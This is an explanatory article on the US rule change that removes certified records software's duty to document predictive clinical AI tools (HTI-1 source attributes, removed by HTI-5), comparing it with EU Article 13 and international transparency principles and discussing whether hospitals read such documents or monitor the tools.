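| Performance (5) | Catches 80 percent of cases in the developer's data and 65 percent elsewhere | 3 |
| Maintenance (4) | The developer checks accuracy every three months | 2 |
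| Updates (2) | The developer retrains the model every year | 2 |

Developers could therefore leave 11 of the 31 blank, as long as the software indicated that the information was unavailable. Under the regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the 11 include the results of outside testing, evidence that the tool improved patients' health, and its accuracy on the hospital's own data. These are some of the facts a buyer most needs. For example, a developer whose sepsis tool had never been tested independently could comply by marking the test results as unavailable.

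That admission would still be useful. A blank entry for external validation would have given hospitals a reason to test Epic's first sepsis model, which missed most cases, on their own patients before adopting it.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including unreliable results, unfairness and poor security. According to ONC's guidance on the criterion, *Decision support interventions*, both duties applied to any tool the developer offered as part of its certified product, even if another company had built it. *ONC HTI-1*, a governance guide for academic medical centres, tells hospitals they must supply all 31 attributes for models they build themselves. This seems to be a misreading, since the regulation covers tools the software developer supplies, but it has apparently led some hospitals to document their own models better.

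### What HTI-5 removes, and when

In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have dropped 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revised seven. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version, released in October 2026, dropped only 14 and revised seven. It still removed the source attributes for predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that the rule also ends the risk management duty and the requirement to keep source attributes and risk management practices up to date.

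ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026 in its review, also titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had scheduled the change to decision support for the main effective date, not 1 January.

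In early December 2026, developers therefore still have the old duty to provide the source attributes. It lasts until the 28th, and few are likely to put much work into documents they can soon withdraw.

### ONC's reasons

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, lists three reasons ONC gave: that clinicians rarely opened the documents during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. In its proposal, ONC had also objected that technology companies outside the certification scheme could sell similar tools without documenting them.

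Little evidence supports the claim about clinicians. According to the California letter, ONC wrote in the proposal that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to use the information. It added that no public evidence showed any doctor, nurse or administrator ever opening, recording or changing a source attribute. This lack of evidence does not establish that the documents go unread, and no count of how often people opened them seems to be public. Records software can log which pages people open, so ONC could have asked developers for figures.

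ONC also made its proposal before the duty had applied for a full year, which left researchers very little time to study a new document and publish the results. AMIA (2026), an association of more than 6,000 health informatics professionals, asked ONC how it had searched for evidence and whether it had monitored the requirement.

Still, ONC is probably right about nurses and doctors at the bedside. A nurse with a sick patient has no reason to read about a model's training data, and few probably do.

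The argument about cost is harder to assess. The department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers every criterion ONC dropped or revised, so it doesn't show the cost of the source attributes alone. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records software developers, broadly welcomed the rule in a brief statement that didn't mention the attributes. AMIA pointed out that developers had already done the initial work, so the remaining cost was mostly maintenance. However, maintenance may be most of the work for a tool whose accuracy can change.

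ONC's argument that others can oversee these tools has two gaps. First, FDA doesn't regulate all of them, and its January 2026 guidance on decision support widened the range of software it will not oversee. Second, the anti-discrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables such as race, sex, age or disability. Hospitals could look up these variables in the source attributes. After 28 December they will have the same duty, but may have to get this information from developers that no longer have to provide it.

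### Purchasing, governance and safety teams

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers when it judged the documents. AMIA wrote that the documents are generally meant to help a health system evaluate tools, not to guide a clinician's decision about one patient. Health systems ask vendors for model cards when considering whether to buy AI, and can then use the cards to train staff.

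The Health IT End-Users Alliance (2026), whose members include hospitals and doctors, said the documents help buyers choose suitable tools that are worth the money. In *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, company founder Michael Craige names purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees as the intended readers. He argues that without a standard document, each buyer will have to investigate every algorithm separately.

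These groups offer better evidence that hospitals want the information than that hospitals used it. California's letter draws on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that began in 2022. Many hospitals told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased, and that vendors treated important details as trade secrets. This is good evidence of a problem, but the inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply source attributes, so it provides little evidence about whether the attributes helped.

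The letter also cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People who join such a coalition are likely to think so, and almost anyone would agree. Data on how often hospitals rejected a tool, or changed how they used one, because of its source attributes would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have published any.

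Documents may be useful even if nobody reads them. AMIA says its physician members would distrust a tool if they couldn't see how its developers had trained it, even though they might not look. A developer that has to publish its test results may also test more carefully. But doctors' trust is good only if the tool deserves it, and a document that nobody ever checks is poor evidence that it does.

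### Whether the duty or its placement failed

Even if the documents worked well, few people would open them. Suppose a hospital with 20,000 patients a year is choosing between two sepsis tools that each catch 80 percent of cases. Their documents show that one has a specificity of 90 percent and the other 95 percent. If 2 percent of patients have sepsis, the second tool would raise 980 fewer false alarms a year. At five minutes per alarm, that would save about 82 hours a year.

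If five committee members each spend two hours on the documents, the reading takes ten hours. The expected benefit would make up for that time within a year if the reading had a one-in-eight chance of changing the hospital's choice of tool. A log of who opened the documents would show five readers that year, perhaps out of several hundred staff. The nurses who receive the alerts would gain much less from reading the documents, because they can't choose another tool.

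HTI-1 required developers to give "a limited set of identified users" access to this information, not to show all of it to every nurse. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, lists three acceptable ways to provide it: direct display, a further screen or a link. Pennic overstates the requirement by describing it as a display for clinicians at the point of care. A hospital could have complied while giving access mainly to its AI committee, so low bedside use is poor evidence against the duty.

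A better argument for ONC would have been that records software is an odd place for the documents if committees are their main readers. A hospital comparing products has not yet bought most of them. It can read the attributes of a tool that came with its existing software before switching it on, but for any other tool it has to ask the vendor. A public website would serve buyers better and would probably cost developers less than building screens into their products.

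This is a reason to move the documents, and AMIA suggested central or public repositories. Craige proposed a machine-readable format that hospitals could check automatically after each update. The End-Users Alliance asked ONC either to offer an alternative, or to keep the duty and publish users' views on which items were useful. ONC could have removed the display requirement, cut the attributes that committees never used, and kept the rest.

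Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The governance guide for academic medical centres already includes source attributes in its checklist for new tools. A large university hospital can probably insist on them, but a small rural one that depends on a single records vendor has much less bargaining power. It could treat a vendor's refusal as a bad sign, but that helps little if it can't easily switch. AMIA and the American College of Physicians (ACP 2026) also worry that developers will start charging for features that certification used to require.

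### Article 13 and the 2024 principles

The European Union is introducing a similar duty while the United States removes its own. Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks, how staff can oversee it and what maintenance it needs. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people and what data it relies on.

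Article 13 requires instructions for "deployers", the organisations that use a system, so a hospital is the main reader in law as well as in practice. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow these instructions and use them to monitor the system. HTI-1, by contrast, gave hospitals information without requiring them to read it or act on it.

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask developers to consider who needs information, what they need and why, and where, when and how to provide it. A hospital might need detailed test results when it buys a device, while a clinician might need a short warning at a risky step. The regulators treat the placement and timing of information as part of transparency, which is close to what HTI-1's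 defenders argue.

| | HTI-1 source attributes | AI Act, Article 13 | 2024 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | A limited set of identified users | Organisations that use the system | Clinicians, patients, managers and others |
| Content | 31 set items, 11 of which may be blank | Set topics, some only where appropriate | Broad topics, adapted to each audience |
| Legal force | Condition of voluntary certification | Binding | Advisory |
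| Dates | January 2025 to 28 December 2026 | From 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices | Since June 2024 |

Article 13 is more flexible than a fixed list, which should help developers avoid padding but makes their instructions harder to compare. If one company reports specificity and another reports only overall accuracy, a buyer can't tell which sepsis tool will give fewer false alarms. HTI-1's fixed list made comparison easier, though it didn't require developers to use the same measures either.

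European hospitals will have some documents before 2028, because EU device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions for use, but these may lack much of the detail. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, an interview-based European study, reports that clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers. It recommends a compulsory standard document like the leaflet that comes with a medicine.

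### What clinicians want to know about a tool

The information doctors say they want depends heavily on when they expect to read it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), researchers emailed a survey to 79 surgical and emergency doctors about AI advice on blood transfusion for severe bleeding. Of the 19 who took part, 17 wanted the system to recommend a treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need a transfusion, and 15 wanted the patient data behind the advice. Only three wanted information on how developers had built the model, and three wanted information on its performance.

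By contrast, 72 percent of physicians in an American Medical Association survey, which AMIA cites, said that performance and validation data would be useful, and 78 percent wanted to know how the tool's performance is monitored. The two surveys don't conflict, because the first was about what to show during an emergency and the second was about AI tools in general. Together they suggest that doctors want somebody to have checked the performance figures, but don't want to read them during an emergency.

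In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), participants at Geneva University Hospitals sorted cards by importance, and 84 percent rated the right to request human review as essential. Sixty-eight percent gave the same rating to each of documentation of training data, the factors behind a decision, and the model's confidence. Participants wanted more transparency as the AI's role grew from informing patients to choosing treatments.

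Whatever clinicians prefer, the errors described earlier suggest that bedside staff need a shorter list: which patients the tool tends to miss, what share of its alarms are true on their ward, and what it can't take into account. HTI-1's 31 attributes covered parts of this, but a nurse would have had to pick out the two or three useful ones. A hospital's safety team could read the full document and put those facts on one page for staff training.

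### How complete the documents are

Developers tend to describe what a tool is for more fully than where it fails. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards for AI in general, not only medical tools. Almost all stated the intended use, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. None explained how the developers made predictions interpretable, and none discussed trade-offs such as accuracy against fairness. To prevent omission errors, an overseer needs this missing information more than the rest of the card.

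Public documents on medical devices have gaps too. Craige cites a 2025 analysis that found that most summaries companies file for FDA's most common clearance route lack details on study design, sample size and patient demographics. He adds that randomised trials supported fewer than 2 percent of cleared AI devices. FDA may see more than the public summary contains, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device usually can't.

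Documents that try to be complete can instead be too long to read. *AID-RT*, a model card for AI in radiotherapy, has 198 fields, 131 of them compulsory. At one minute per field, the compulsory ones alone would take more than two hours to read. This might be reasonable for a physicist who will use the model to plan thousands of treatments, but each member of a committee that reviews 30 tools a year would spend more than 65 hours reading. *SMART*, another template for clinical AI, has seven sections, so each reader can at least go to the relevant part.

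A long document can also hide a serious weakness, much as many true alarms can hide the one that matters. The FDA's advice to put the most relevant information first would help. A sepsis tool's document could begin with its sensitivity, the share of its alarms that are true, and the groups it performs worst on, and give the funding source later.

### Whether hospitals check tools after launch

Even a complete document describes how a tool performed on other hospitals' patients, so each hospital still has to measure performance for itself.

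Many hospitals do not assess AI models for accuracy or bias. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites survey data in which 47 percent of hospitals had not assessed accuracy and 51 percent had no procedure for assessing bias. In other data it cites, 71 percent of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed accuracy and 57 percent assessed bias. The restriction to adopters may explain the higher rates. The review also reports that only 44 percent of hospitals checked locally for bias, although they were using models from their records vendor.

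These figures probably overstate how many hospitals keep monitoring a tool's accuracy. A hospital that tested the tool once before launch could truthfully say it had assessed accuracy, but that test would miss any later decline.

The figures can support either side of the argument over HTI-5. If hospitals rarely check tools themselves, they depend more on the developer's documents and monitoring. But hospitals that don't test for accuracy may not read the documents carefully either, so a disclosure rule alone might change little. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector asked HHS for help evaluating and governing AI tools.

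Monitoring can reveal things that no document written before launch could contain. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests and human review raised the total to 84 percent, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. If the AI was designed to pass doubtful requests to people, many of these cases were not AI errors. Either way, the records show how much the human reviewers contributed, which few hospitals could say about their own software.

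A hospital could keep similar records of the alerts its staff accept and override. These records would help it find false alarms, but not missed cases. To find missed cases, the hospital would have to review patients later diagnosed with sepsis and count how many the tool never flagged.
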